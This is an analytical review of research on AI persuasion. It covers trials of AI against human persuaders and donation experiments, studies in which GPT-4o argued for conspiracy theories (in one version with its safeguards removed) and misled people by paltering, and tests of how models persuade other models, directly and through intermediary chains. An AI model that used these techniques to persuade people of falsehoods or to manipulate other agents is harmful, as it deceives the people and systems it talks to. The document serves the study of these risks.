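The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The last row uses a slightly different comparison from the others, between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

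Averages could conceal a few people who were as persuasive as the AI, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was four points below the AI's. Of participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

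The AI's lead depended on how much and how fast it could write. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Nobody imposes that limit outside an experiment, so the unrestricted comparison is the relevant one for text chat.

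The comparison may not be the relevant one in other settings. The platform blocked copying and pasting for everyone, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, although a real campaigner might paste in prepared answers. All conversations were written and between strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold in speech, or against a persuader the listener already knows and trusts.

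### Real donations

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that attitude change did not predict behaviour, so their last experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

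Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking with Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The paper reports that Claude was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

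Claude increased both the share of people who donated and the amount donors gave. The money was real, but it was a small windfall participants had just received, and the canvassers worked by text. The experiment didn't test who would raise more on a doorstep, or who would persuade someone to set up a monthly payment from their salary.

### Persuading people of things that are false

Most political statements can't be marked true or false, so a shift in attitude doesn't show whether the listener became better or worse informed. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) used conspiracy theories, most of which are very poorly supported by evidence. Each of 2,724 Americans described a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100,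 so that their confidence could rise or fall, and then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The safeguards made almost no difference, and the model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it.

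No group had a neutral conversation, so these figures are changes from each person's own starting point. The gap between the two arms is a sound randomised estimate, but the apparent symmetry is less certain. If belief would have risen by two points anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 11.7 points up and 14.1 down.

The averages also hid a difference in the size of individual shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Smaller shifts were more common among those who heard the case for their theory.

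In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.8 points. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory but stopped supporting it as it presented the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. The remaining effect seems to have come from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by leaving out context. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will not catch paltering.

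Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them and talked with a second AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction protected participants, but it also prevented the study from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Ethical trials that try to persuade people of falsehoods will usually have the same limitation.

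### Months later, and guessing the study's purpose

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the three attitude experiments rate the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero), leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

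The AI kept 14% of its effect on beliefs and the humans kept 5%, but this doesn't show that beliefs changed by an AI last longer. Given the uncertainty in the human figure, the remaining human effect could be as large as 1.9 points, or about a quarter of the original effect. The researchers claim only that the AI's effect didn't fade faster.

The follow-up is also relevant to a long-standing worry that participants in such experiments may give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has just spent a quarter of an hour hearing arguments for a policy can guess what those answers are. A neutral chat doesn't control for this, because it gives participants no such hint. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that politeness or inattention can't easily explain an effect that is still present after months. This is a reasonable defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker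 one of the 11 points that disappeared. Those may have been real changes of mind that wore off, or answers that participants never quite believed.

Two other features of the trials help more in judging whether politeness explains the immediate effect. People who talked with a human persuader had the same reason to please the researchers as people who talked with the AI, so politeness alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups. And in the donation experiment, participants had to give up money to please the researchers.

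### The charge of stimulus and response

The communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that these trials treat persuasion as stimulus and response, in which a message produces a change in attitude, and overlook how the listener interprets the exchange. They accept that randomised trials are essential for establishing cause, but object that the field does little else.

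Wardle and colleagues draw on transcripts from an earlier trial by Costello and two colleagues, in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because of their beliefs about the chatbot. One thought it believed anything put in writing, and another refused to continue because "I can't argue with a computer." The same argument may strike one person as expert advice and another as company propaganda, and ratings taken only before and after the conversation don't show whether an argument failed because it was weak or because the person distrusted the speaker. Wardle and colleagues also worry that failed attempts may harden some people's beliefs or turn them against AI generally, even when the average result shows success.

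Another objection is that researchers don't control the treatment. In that trial, a one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of conversation, no two exchanges were alike, and the chatbot often used counselling techniques that nobody had told it to use.

This last point doesn't invalidate the results, because random assignment works even if every participant has a different conversation. The trial estimates the average effect of being assigned to a particular model with particular instructions, just as a trial of talking therapy estimates the average effect of being assigned to that therapy. But the result applies to that model and those instructions, not to "AI" in general. The *Science* study partly addresses this limitation by randomly varying both, using 19 models and eight sets of instructions.

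Researchers have done less to measure how participants see the chatbot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people beforehand whether they generally trusted AI and found no consistent link with how far their beliefs moved. That counts against the idea that prior trust determines how far people are persuaded, but one question about trust doesn't measure whether someone thinks a chatbot is naive, biased or run by a political opponent. Researchers could easily add questions about these views to the first survey.

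Reading the conversations would reveal more, but they aren't always available. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues put all of theirs online. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its transcripts to be shared, because they often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed could be used to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore released 24 examples, along with measurements computed from the rest. Wardle and colleagues also warn that people may be identifiable from what they disclose even after their names are removed, but the close reading they call for requires that someone outside the original team can see the text.

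## Testing direct influence on other models

Replacing the human participant with a second model makes a persuasion test much cheaper. An experimenter can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, start every target model from the same position, and have persuaders argue for falsehoods without misleading people. The effect on models also matters in itself when agents act on one another's messages.

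### The round-robin test

In a round-robin test, every model plays both persuader and target against every other model, and often against a copy of itself. The results fit in one table. In this made-up example, each cell gives the average shift in points on a 100-point scale:

| Persuader | Target A | Target B | Target C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Model B | 12 | 28 | 44 | 28 |
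| Model C | 8 | 26 | 44 | 26 |
| Average | 10 | 28 | 46 | |

The average at the end of each row is that model's persuasiveness, and the average at the bottom of each column is that model's susceptibility. Susceptibility varies much more here (10 to 46 points) than persuasiveness does (26 to 30).

Both averages depend on which models take part. If model C dropped out as a target, A and B would tie at 20 points, even though their effects on the remaining targets would not change. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret without the full table. The persuaders must also argue for the same claims, against targets that start from the same positions. The number of conversations rises with the square of the number of models. Five models make 25 pairs, so testing each pair on 961 claims takes 24,025 conversations.

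### Conversations scored by the target

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) uses a round-robin test in which a persuader model converses with a target model. The target first reads a claim, writes its view, and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader must then argue for the claim, whatever its own opinion, without seeing the target's ratings. After each of the persuader's messages, the target replies and rates its agreement again.

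The persuader sends one message in the short version and up to four in the long version, which has at most nine turns. The target always takes the last turn, responding to a new prompt that says the conversation is over, restates the claim, and asks for a final view and rating. If the target's rating reaches 5 before then, the conversation skips to this last step. For each claim, a target model opens with the same message and rating whichever persuader it faces, so different starting points can't explain differences within a column.

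The claims included 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. The other 817 were false answers to factual questions, taken from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Bozdag and colleagues score each conversation by normalised change, the share of the available distance that the target moved. Zhao and colleagues later used the same measure for their own opinion questions. It puts all conversations on one scale, but it can distort comparisons between targets. The models' opening ratings clustered at 2 and 4, and some models started closer to agreement than others, with average ratings from 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 3.41 for Llama-3.3-70B. A model that often starts at 4 may look more susceptible because it needs to move only one step to get the maximum score. The researchers also publish the unnormalised changes, which helps address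 this problem. Comparing targets only on conversations that began at the same rating would also help.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and roughly 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. The ranking of persuaders stayed much the same whether they sent one message or four, and whether the claims were opinions or falsehoods, but the ranking of targets by susceptibility changed with these conditions. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o was comparatively hard to persuade with one message, but after four it had shifted more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3 Haiku had become the most susceptible. On false claims, the two GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant target. When the researchers later added newer models, o4-mini was both the most persuasive and the hardest to persuade.

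Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rankings are mainly useful as evidence about the method. A model's susceptibility varied too much with the kind of claim and the number of messages for a single score to describe it.

For most persuaders, the first two messages had the most influence, so lengthening the conversation may add little information for the extra compute. Most persuaders also did better on claims they agreed with in private ratings, so a persuader's score partly depends on how well the claims match its opinions. Having each model argue both for and against every claim would reduce that advantage.

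### Can the target's rating be trusted?

All these scores depend on the target's report of its own position. Bozdag and colleagues checked whether those reports were stable by asking five models about the same opinions five times. Four gave nearly the same rating each time, while Llama-3.1-8B varied by about half a point. Yet those four models' usual answer matched their opening rating in the conversations only 57% to 75% of the time. Since their repeated answers were consistent, the mismatch suggests that some difference in how the question was asked had shifted their ratings before any persuasion began. The persuasion scores count the whole change from the opening rating, so they include any such shift. A control condition in which the target has a neutral conversation and then rates the claim again would provide a baseline to subtract.

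The claim under discussion can also change during a conversation. In one run, Claude 3 Haiku had to persuade Llama-3.3-70B that a watched pot never boils. The target replied that watching has no effect on the water. Haiku then suggested instead that the wait only feels longer. The target agreed with this new version, so its rating rose to "completely support". When the final prompt restated the original claim, the rating fell to "completely oppose". Using the last rating from within the conversation would have wrongly counted this run as a complete success.

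On false claims, average agreement fell at this final step for every persuader. Bozdag and colleagues suggest that these reversals can help identify sycophancy, in which a model goes along with whoever it is talking to.

Restating the claim doesn't catch every misunderstanding. One target fully supported the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, with the explanation that the idea could be a useful joke for teaching children about nutrition. To see how common such cases were, the researchers had GPT-4o label the stance of about 5,000 final messages. Its labels matched the targets' ratings 95% of the time for opinions and 87% for false claims.

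They also gave the targets multiple-choice questions after the conversation. On false claims, Llama-3.3-70B chose an option on the same side as its rating only 69% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Of the targets that expressed support for a false answer, between 64% and 78%, depending on the model, seem to have also picked that answer from a list that included the correct one. With ratings alone, the rest would have counted as persuaded too.

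Twelve graduate students then read 125 conversations and judged the target's position from what it wrote. Their choice between agree, neutral and disagree matched the target's own rating 76% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.63), so the ratings fit the models' writing reasonably well. But the students weren't being persuaded themselves, so we can't tell from their judgements whether the same arguments would persuade a person.

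The evidence on that point is thinner because it comes from only three Claude models. They ranked in the same order as in the Anthropic study of human readers: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku, then Claude 2. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a test with no validity would produce this match one time in six.

Asking a model to judge arguments directly is no better. Bozdag and colleagues took pairs of arguments from the same Anthropic data and asked models which had persuaded people more. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time and Llama-3-70B 49.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as a reason to measure shifts in a target instead. Researchers could test that view directly by showing the same pairs to model targets and checking whether the arguments that shifted people more also shifted the models more.

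### When the target matters more than the persuader

Zhao and colleagues used much shorter exchanges, in which the persuader sends one message and the target gives one answer. They tested seven models. Three of these have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and were tested with it both on and off, making ten modes in total. Some questions were matters of opinion, and the others came from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. On these, the persuader had to defend a wrong answer to a question the target had answered correctly.

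The researchers arranged the models by mathematical ability. The persuasion rate clearly rose along a row, from strong targets to weak ones, but changed much less down a column, from strong persuaders to weak ones. As in the made-up table above, the choice of target mattered more than the choice of persuader.

The choice of target models matters when comparing persuaders. If every persuader succeeds against a target, or none does, the results don't show which persuaders are better. If a study tests a new persuader on a new target, a higher persuasion rate could be due to either one. Testing every persuader on the same set of targets, some easy to persuade and some hard, avoids both problems.

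Weak models may also look more gullible than they are. A model that guesses on four-option questions will still be right about a quarter of the time, but it has little basis for defending those answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited information about the models' confidence. An experimenter could remove most of the guesses by asking each question several times in advance, in different orders, and keeping only those the target always gets right.

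Turning on thinking mode made targets harder to persuade on the exam questions. It lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when persuaders sent only their finished message, and by 10.4 points when they also sent the reasoning they wrote while preparing it. But including that reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 21 points on average.

### Replacing the reasoning with padding

The natural explanation for those 21 points is that the reasoning persuaded the targets. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping the persuader's message and replacing the reasoning that came with it. They ran the test on the exam questions with only one pair of models, Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

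| Text sent with the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding, a filler token with no meaning | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The persuader's conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

The padding, the random tokens and the repeated conclusion were each exactly as long as the reasoning they replaced. The real reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points and the padding raised it by 16, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the reasoning contained.

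The content of the reasoning still mattered in one case. When the reasoning came from another model, Gemini-2.5-flash, the rate fell 14 points below that of the message alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes a message less persuasive. Another possible explanation is that Gemini, a stronger model, wrote in its reasoning that the answer it had to defend was wrong, which gave the target a reason to keep the right one. This text was not matched for length either, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

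Further tests separated the effect of length from that of repetition. With only 20 tokens of padding, the persuasion rate was 47.0%, about the same as with none. It rose steadily with more padding, reaching 67.8% at 1,000 tokens. The researchers then fixed the length at 362 tokens, the average for real reasoning, and filled the space with padding and one or more copies of the concluding sentence. The rate was about 73% with one copy and 73% to 74% with ten, depending on their position, so restating the conclusion once amid padding worked about as well as repeating it ten times.

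The page of random characters added to the argument may have distracted Qwen2.5-7B rather than persuaded it. The model had to reply with a single letter, and the message recommended only one. The long filler may have weakened the influence of the original question and made that letter the easiest to repeat. To distinguish persuasion from distraction, an experimenter could add the same filler to a message that recommends no answer. If the target still abandons its correct answer more often, the filler is causing mistakes as well as agreement. The other rate, which counts moves to an answer that nobody argued for, would measure these mistakes.

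### Controlling for length

When persuaders write different amounts, differences in their measured persuasiveness may be partly due to length. The simplest remedy is to give them all the same length limit, but some will use less of it than others, so the experimenter should report how much each one wrote.

A stricter control adds an arm in which the target reads only a statement of the persuader's position, padded to the length of the real message. The effect of the argument is the real message's persuasion rate minus the rate in that arm. Zhao and colleagues' figures show how much the control can change a result. The persuader's reasoning helped by 19.5 points compared with sending no reasoning, but hurt by about 7 points compared with a one-sentence conclusion and the same total amount of text.

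Longer messages also tend to work better on people. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. In the Reddit data that Chen and colleagues analysed, the length of a reply was the strongest predictor of success both with the original posters and with models playing them. But long replies from people usually contain more arguments, so shortening them removes substance too. Reporting results both with and without a limit is therefore useful, the first to compare how well each side argues in a given space and the second to compare how much influence each would have in unrestricted use.

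### The position of the right answer

In their exam questions, Zhao and colleagues always put the right answer at A and the persuader's answer at D, so a model's preference for certain letters can be mistaken for knowledge and resistance to persuasion. A model that always answers A would get every question right, so all of its answers would qualify for the persuasion test, where it would seem impossible to persuade because it would keep answering A.

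When the researchers swapped the two positions, the persuasion rates changed, but the differences between models followed the same pattern. Their finding that weaker targets are easier to persuade therefore looks sound, but a figure such as 46.3% applies only to this layout. In the substitution test, the differences between arms are more reliable than the individual rates because every arm used the same target and layout. However, a preference for D could still have made the filler look more effective than it was.

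### Do model targets respond like people?

If padding an argument makes it more persuasive to a model, that is useful to know when the target in practice will be a model, but it causes measurement error when the model is standing in for a person. Researchers who use simulated people have checked them in several ways, and some of these checks are easy to pass.

One approach is to look for patterns known from human psychology. People are often more easily persuaded by others like themselves, and *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a similar tendency between model personas as a sanity check. Persuasion scores were lowest when the two personas had nothing in common. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), a simulated person designed to be hard to persuade first became less willing to cut down on meat, then more willing after about three rounds.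 The study likens the early drop to the backlash that persuasion can provoke in people. But models learn from text that describes such patterns, so they may reproduce the general shape without getting the size right, or without responding to the messages that would cause it in a person.

A much harder check compares each simulated person with a real one. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded the views of 391 people in the UK on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant from a description of their demographics and personality. When the researchers also supplied the participant's real starting view, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in either direction in their final views. This is encouraging for estimating averages, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out,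 and the size of individual errors varied considerably between models.

Without the participants' real starting views, none of the six models could reproduce those views, and the shifts they generated from invented ones weren't faithful either. The simulated participants were neutral too often, and they changed their views more often than real people but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. This last failure is the most serious for a persuasion test, because a simulated audience that can't tell a convincing message from a weak one can't be used to choose between them.

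Chen and colleagues' Reddit study suggests why the rankings may differ. Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post, a rough sign of new material, were more likely to persuade the human posters and less likely to persuade the models. An assertive tone was associated with success among people but had no detectable association with success among models. Replies with words such as "we" and "our" were less likely to persuade models, but these words had no reliable association with success among people. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. These are correlations, and people who write assertive replies may differ in other ways from those who write cautious ones. Still, anyone who refined messages against these models would probably learn to stay close to the reader's own wording, which was associated with less success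 among people on Reddit.

The timing of changes seems to carry over somewhat better. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked long conversations between people and models and found that both changed their positions less often as the conversations went on. The decline was steeper for people (a slope of −0.016 per turn, versus −0.011 for models), and both rarely changed position after turn 21.

### A simulated target with explicit beliefs

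Most simulated targets are ordinary models prompted to play a particular person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the target's beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked statements whose probabilities depend on one another. For example, the belief that social media make people stupid might depend on the belief that short videos reduce attention span.

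Each time the persuader writes a message, the system takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate points. It records which belief each point concerns, how relevant it is, which way it pushes, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the target's reply from the updated beliefs.

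For a point that supports a belief, the formula multiplies the odds of that belief by

1 + f × u, where u = 2(p − 0.5)

Here p, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the point supports the persuader's side, and f is the point's force, which depends on its relevance and on whether this target responds to that style of argument. Suppose p is 0.9 and f is 0.5, so u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. If the target gave the belief about short videos a 40% probability, the odds of that belief rise from 0.67 to 0.93, or a probability of 48%. Suppose also that the target would give the main claim an 80% probability if short videos do reduce attention span and 30% if they don't. Its belief in the main claim then rises from 50% to 54%.

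To test the simulation, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records of conversations, with the target's belief after each message, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how human the target seemed. Real people scored 80.0 on average, the network-based target 81.3, and a plainly prompted model 64.7. A model that had the network described in its prompt but didn't use the formula scored 64.2. Since describing the network in the prompt didn't raise the score, the improvement came from using the formula to update the target's beliefs.

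The score level with real people is not conclusive, because the judge was a language model and it rated whether a conversation looked human, not whether the target ended up with the beliefs a real person would. The sample was also small, with 50 conversations of each kind. The paper lists only 32 in the group that supplied the human ones, so some may have been used more than once.

Moore and colleagues also tested how accurate the simulated targets were. They gave each target the starting beliefs of one of 84 people who had discussed the claim about social media, then measured how far its final beliefs and belief changes were from those of real people with similar starting beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for both kinds of prompted model, and 0.151 when they used another person instead of a simulation. The researchers call this a pilot result because the gaps are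 so small. The plainly prompted model was almost as accurate as the network, although it scored 17 points lower for human likeness.

Of the people in this group, 44 shifted by only about 4 points out of 100 towards the persuader's side on average, while the other 40 shifted by about 44 points. Those 40 moved early and then partly drifted back. A simulation in which everyone shifts a little, as in the UK comparison, could therefore match the overall average while getting nearly every individual wrong.

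The prompted models' weaknesses were clearer when the persuader was bad. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeats that the claim is true, or that it is false. Both kinds of prompted model moved 8 to 10 points further on average for this persuader than for GPT-5. One target started at 3% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. It didn't move when GPT-5 argued with it, but rose to 92% when the naive persuader repeated the claim. The network-based target moved about 7 points less for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. The prompted models' results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that restating the conclusion once more had a greater effect than real reasoning.

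The network did better partly because its formula gives weight to logic, emotion and authority, and a bare assertion contains little of any of them. Moore and colleagues also did not test the naive persuader on people. It seems safe to assume that repetition persuades people less well than GPT-5 does, but Langer's photocopier experiment showed that an empty reason can sometimes be nearly as effective as a real one.

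The choice of simulated target also changed which persuader appeared best. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 405 conversations for each persuader and type of target. The naive persuader ranked second of six against the plainly prompted model, first against the model with the network in its prompt, and last against the network itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against the network than against the other two targets. The human participants all talked to GPT-5, which wasn't one of the six, so there is no human ranking to compare with the simulated ones. Testing the naive persuader and two or three of the models on people would provide one.

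## Passing the message through one model

In the tests described so far, the target read the persuader's words directly. A 2023 workshop paper, *Second-order Jailbreaks*, compared networks of two and three agents and found that influence could pass through an intermediary. How much influence gets through depends on what the intermediary does with the message.

### The arms of a fair comparison

Adding an intermediary changes several things at once. The target hears from a different model, in different words, at a different length, and perhaps with different reasons. Comparing a chain with a direct attempt therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused a difference in persuasion. The arms below are a recommended design for separating them. The persuader, its instructions, the topics, the number of turns and the target stay the same in every arm.

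| Arm | What the intermediary does | What the target reads |
|---|---|---|
| No persuader | Writes a neutral account of the topic without seeing the persuader's message | The intermediary's account |
| Direct | Takes no part | The persuader's message |
| Word-for-word relay | Forwards the message unchanged | The persuader's message, under the intermediary's name |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the message but keeps every claim and reason | The reworded message |
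| Neutral retelling | Tells the target about the message in its own way, with no position to defend | The retelling |
| Favourable retelling | Does the same, with instructions to support the persuader's position | The retelling |
| Opposed retelling | Does the same, with instructions to oppose it | The retelling |

The persuader should write one message per topic, which the experimenter stores and reuses in every arm. Otherwise, an unusually good argument in one arm could look like an effect of the intermediary. A single message is a better place to start than a longer conversation, where each message depends on the reply before it and so can't be reused. The experimenter also shouldn't tell the persuader whether its message will go through an intermediary, since that might change what it writes.

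The difference between the direct arm and the no-persuader arm is the effect of the message without an intermediary. Changes without a persuader can be common. In a study of debates between models over exam questions, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models changed 37% of their answers after merely reflecting on them. The figure varied greatly between models, and not all of those changes would have been towards a persuader's position.

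The word-for-word relay uses the same words as the direct arm, so a difference between the two comes from the apparent source. For example, a target might trust its own assistant more than a stranger. Software should do the copying, because a model asked to copy a long text may alter it. If the target sees no names, the two arms are identical, and the gap between their results is a rough estimate of how much the rates vary by chance.

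Comparing the paraphrase with the relay isolates the effect of wording. Rewording can change a message substantially. *CLEAR* (2025) studied models rewriting people's arguments and found that they shortened the texts by about 5% to 37% on average and made the arguments more coherent and persuasive. The study evaluated the texts and did not measure whether readers changed their positions, but its results are a reason to expect a paraphrase and its original to have different effects. The experimenter should check that the paraphrase keeps every reason and record its length, since padding alone made messages more persuasive to a model, as described in the previous section.

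The intermediary may choose what to keep, leave out or add in the neutral retelling but not in the paraphrase, so the difference between those two arms measures the effect of that freedom. Comparing the favourable and opposed retellings with the neutral one shows how much the intermediary's position matters.

A favourable intermediary would argue for the road charge even if it had never heard from the persuader. Suppose 8% of targets switch in the no-persuader arm, 30% switch after talking to a favourable intermediary that never saw the persuader's message, and 40% switch after a favourable intermediary retells the message. The message added only 10 points, but comparing the retelling with the no-persuader arm would put its effect at 32. The favourable and opposed intermediaries therefore each need their own no-persuader arm, which brings the total to nine arms.

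Published results should also include the exact wording of the intermediary's instructions. The telephone-game study in *The PIMMUR Principles* varied the instruction, sending 20 texts through chains of 15 model calls, five times each, under three versions: pass the text on as accurately as possible, simply relay it, or pass it on as inaccurately as possible. "Neutral" could describe either of the first two, so readers can't tell from that word alone what the intermediary was asked to do.

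### The rate for the whole chain

Let r be the chance that the persuader wins over the intermediary. Let s₁ be the target's persuasion rate when that happens, and s₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

whole-chain rate = r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀

If r is 0.6, s₁ is 0.5 and s₀ is 0.1, the rate is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, or 34%.

Suppose the same persuader gets 54% of targets to switch when it addresses them directly, and 8% switch with no persuader. The retained share is the effect through the intermediary divided by the direct effect, both taken over the same baseline:

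retained share = (0.34 − 0.08) / (0.54 − 0.08) = 0.26 / 0.46 ≈ 0.57

The intermediary passed on a little over half of the persuader's effect. Dividing 34 by 54 would give 0.63, which is too high because both rates include the 8% who would have switched anyway. A share above 1 means the intermediary strengthened the message, and a negative share means fewer targets switched than with no persuader. The numerator and denominator are both estimates, so the share is less certain than either rate.

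The formula also helps locate the loss. In this example, if the persuader won over every intermediary, the whole-chain rate would be 50% and the retained share 0.91, so most of the loss comes from the 40% of intermediaries the persuader failed to convince, and very little from convinced intermediaries arguing badly.

Another chain could reach 34% with r at 0.2, s₁ at 0.5 and s₀ at 0.3. Here the persuader rarely changes the intermediary's stated position, but the target still often switches. An intermediary can pass on an argument without accepting it, for instance by quoting it to disagree with it. Checking only whether the intermediary's stated position had changed would miss most of the influence in this chain.

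To measure r, the experimenter has to ask the intermediary for its position after it reads the message. The question could affect what it writes next, because a model that has just answered "support" may go on to defend that answer. Because the intermediary is a model, the experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the question in the copy, and letting the original continue without it.

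The formula is exact when all three numbers come from the same runs, but it can fail when an experimenter tests each link separately and combines the averages. Suppose half the topics are easy, and on these the persuader wins over the intermediary 90% of the time and a convinced intermediary wins over the target 70% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 30%. If s₀ is 10% throughout, the averages are the same as before (r = 0.6, s₁ = 0.5), and the formula again gives 34%. But the true rate is 64% on the easy topics and 16% on the hard ones, or 40% overall. The formula's result is too low because arguments that convince the intermediary also tend to convince the target, which the averages don't show. Applying the formula to each topic before averaging corrects the error.

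### Chains tested by Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues tested chains as well as pairs. In a chain, model A tries to persuade model B, and B then tries to persuade model C. B reads A's message, gives an answer, and argues to C for that answer. If A fails to persuade B, C reads an argument for a position other than A's.

This procedure doesn't match any of the arms above. B's prompt for writing to C contains the question and the answer to defend, but not A's message. B therefore writes a new argument, and only the conclusion has to pass from A to C. The experiment shows whether a position can spread through a chain of persuaded models, but not what happens to an argument when a model retells it.

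In one chain, the persuasion rate fell from 54.2% when A addressed C directly to 19.6% when A's influence went through B. In another, it rose from 63.9% to 65.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain can weaken or strengthen persuasion, depending on the models in it.

The fall is far too large to be due to chance, even if the chain was tested on only 100 questions. The share of the effect retained is harder to estimate because there was no arm without a persuader to provide a baseline. The share would be 0.36 with a baseline of zero and 0.25 with a baseline of 8%.

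Whether the rise of 1.6 points exceeds chance depends on the number of questions, which the paper doesn't give for individual chains. The full set of opinion questions had 1,000 claims. The factual set had almost 10,000 questions, but only those that the target first answered correctly counted. The standard error of the difference between two rates, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

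√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n is the number of questions behind each. With 1,000 claims, this comes to 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the data can't show that the chain strengthened anything. The interval would exclude zero only with about 6,900 questions in each condition. That is possible for the factual questions but not for the opinion ones, from which the example probably comes.

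Asking the same questions in both conditions can make the comparison more precise, because it removes differences between easy and hard questions. With 1,000 claims, a rise of 1.6 points means the chain succeeded on 16 more claims than the direct attempt. That would exceed chance only if the two conditions had different outcomes on fewer than about 67 claims. Such close agreement is unlikely, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary between runs. Simply repeating the direct attempt would probably change many answers. The researchers also tested many combinations of models, and among many chains with no real effect, some will show a small rise by luck. The 1.6-point rise is therefore best read as no detectable change.

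An appendix to the paper contains much stronger evidence that a chain can outperform a direct attempt. Zhao and colleagues always used Llama-3-8B as the persuader and DeepSeek-R1 as the final target. They placed up to three intermediaries between them: Qwen2.5-7B, and Hunyuan-7B with its thinking mode on or off.

| Chain | Persuasion rate, opinion questions | Persuasion rate, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
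| Direct | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One intermediary | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two intermediaries | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two intermediaries, order swapped | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three intermediaries | 21.2% | 5.7% |

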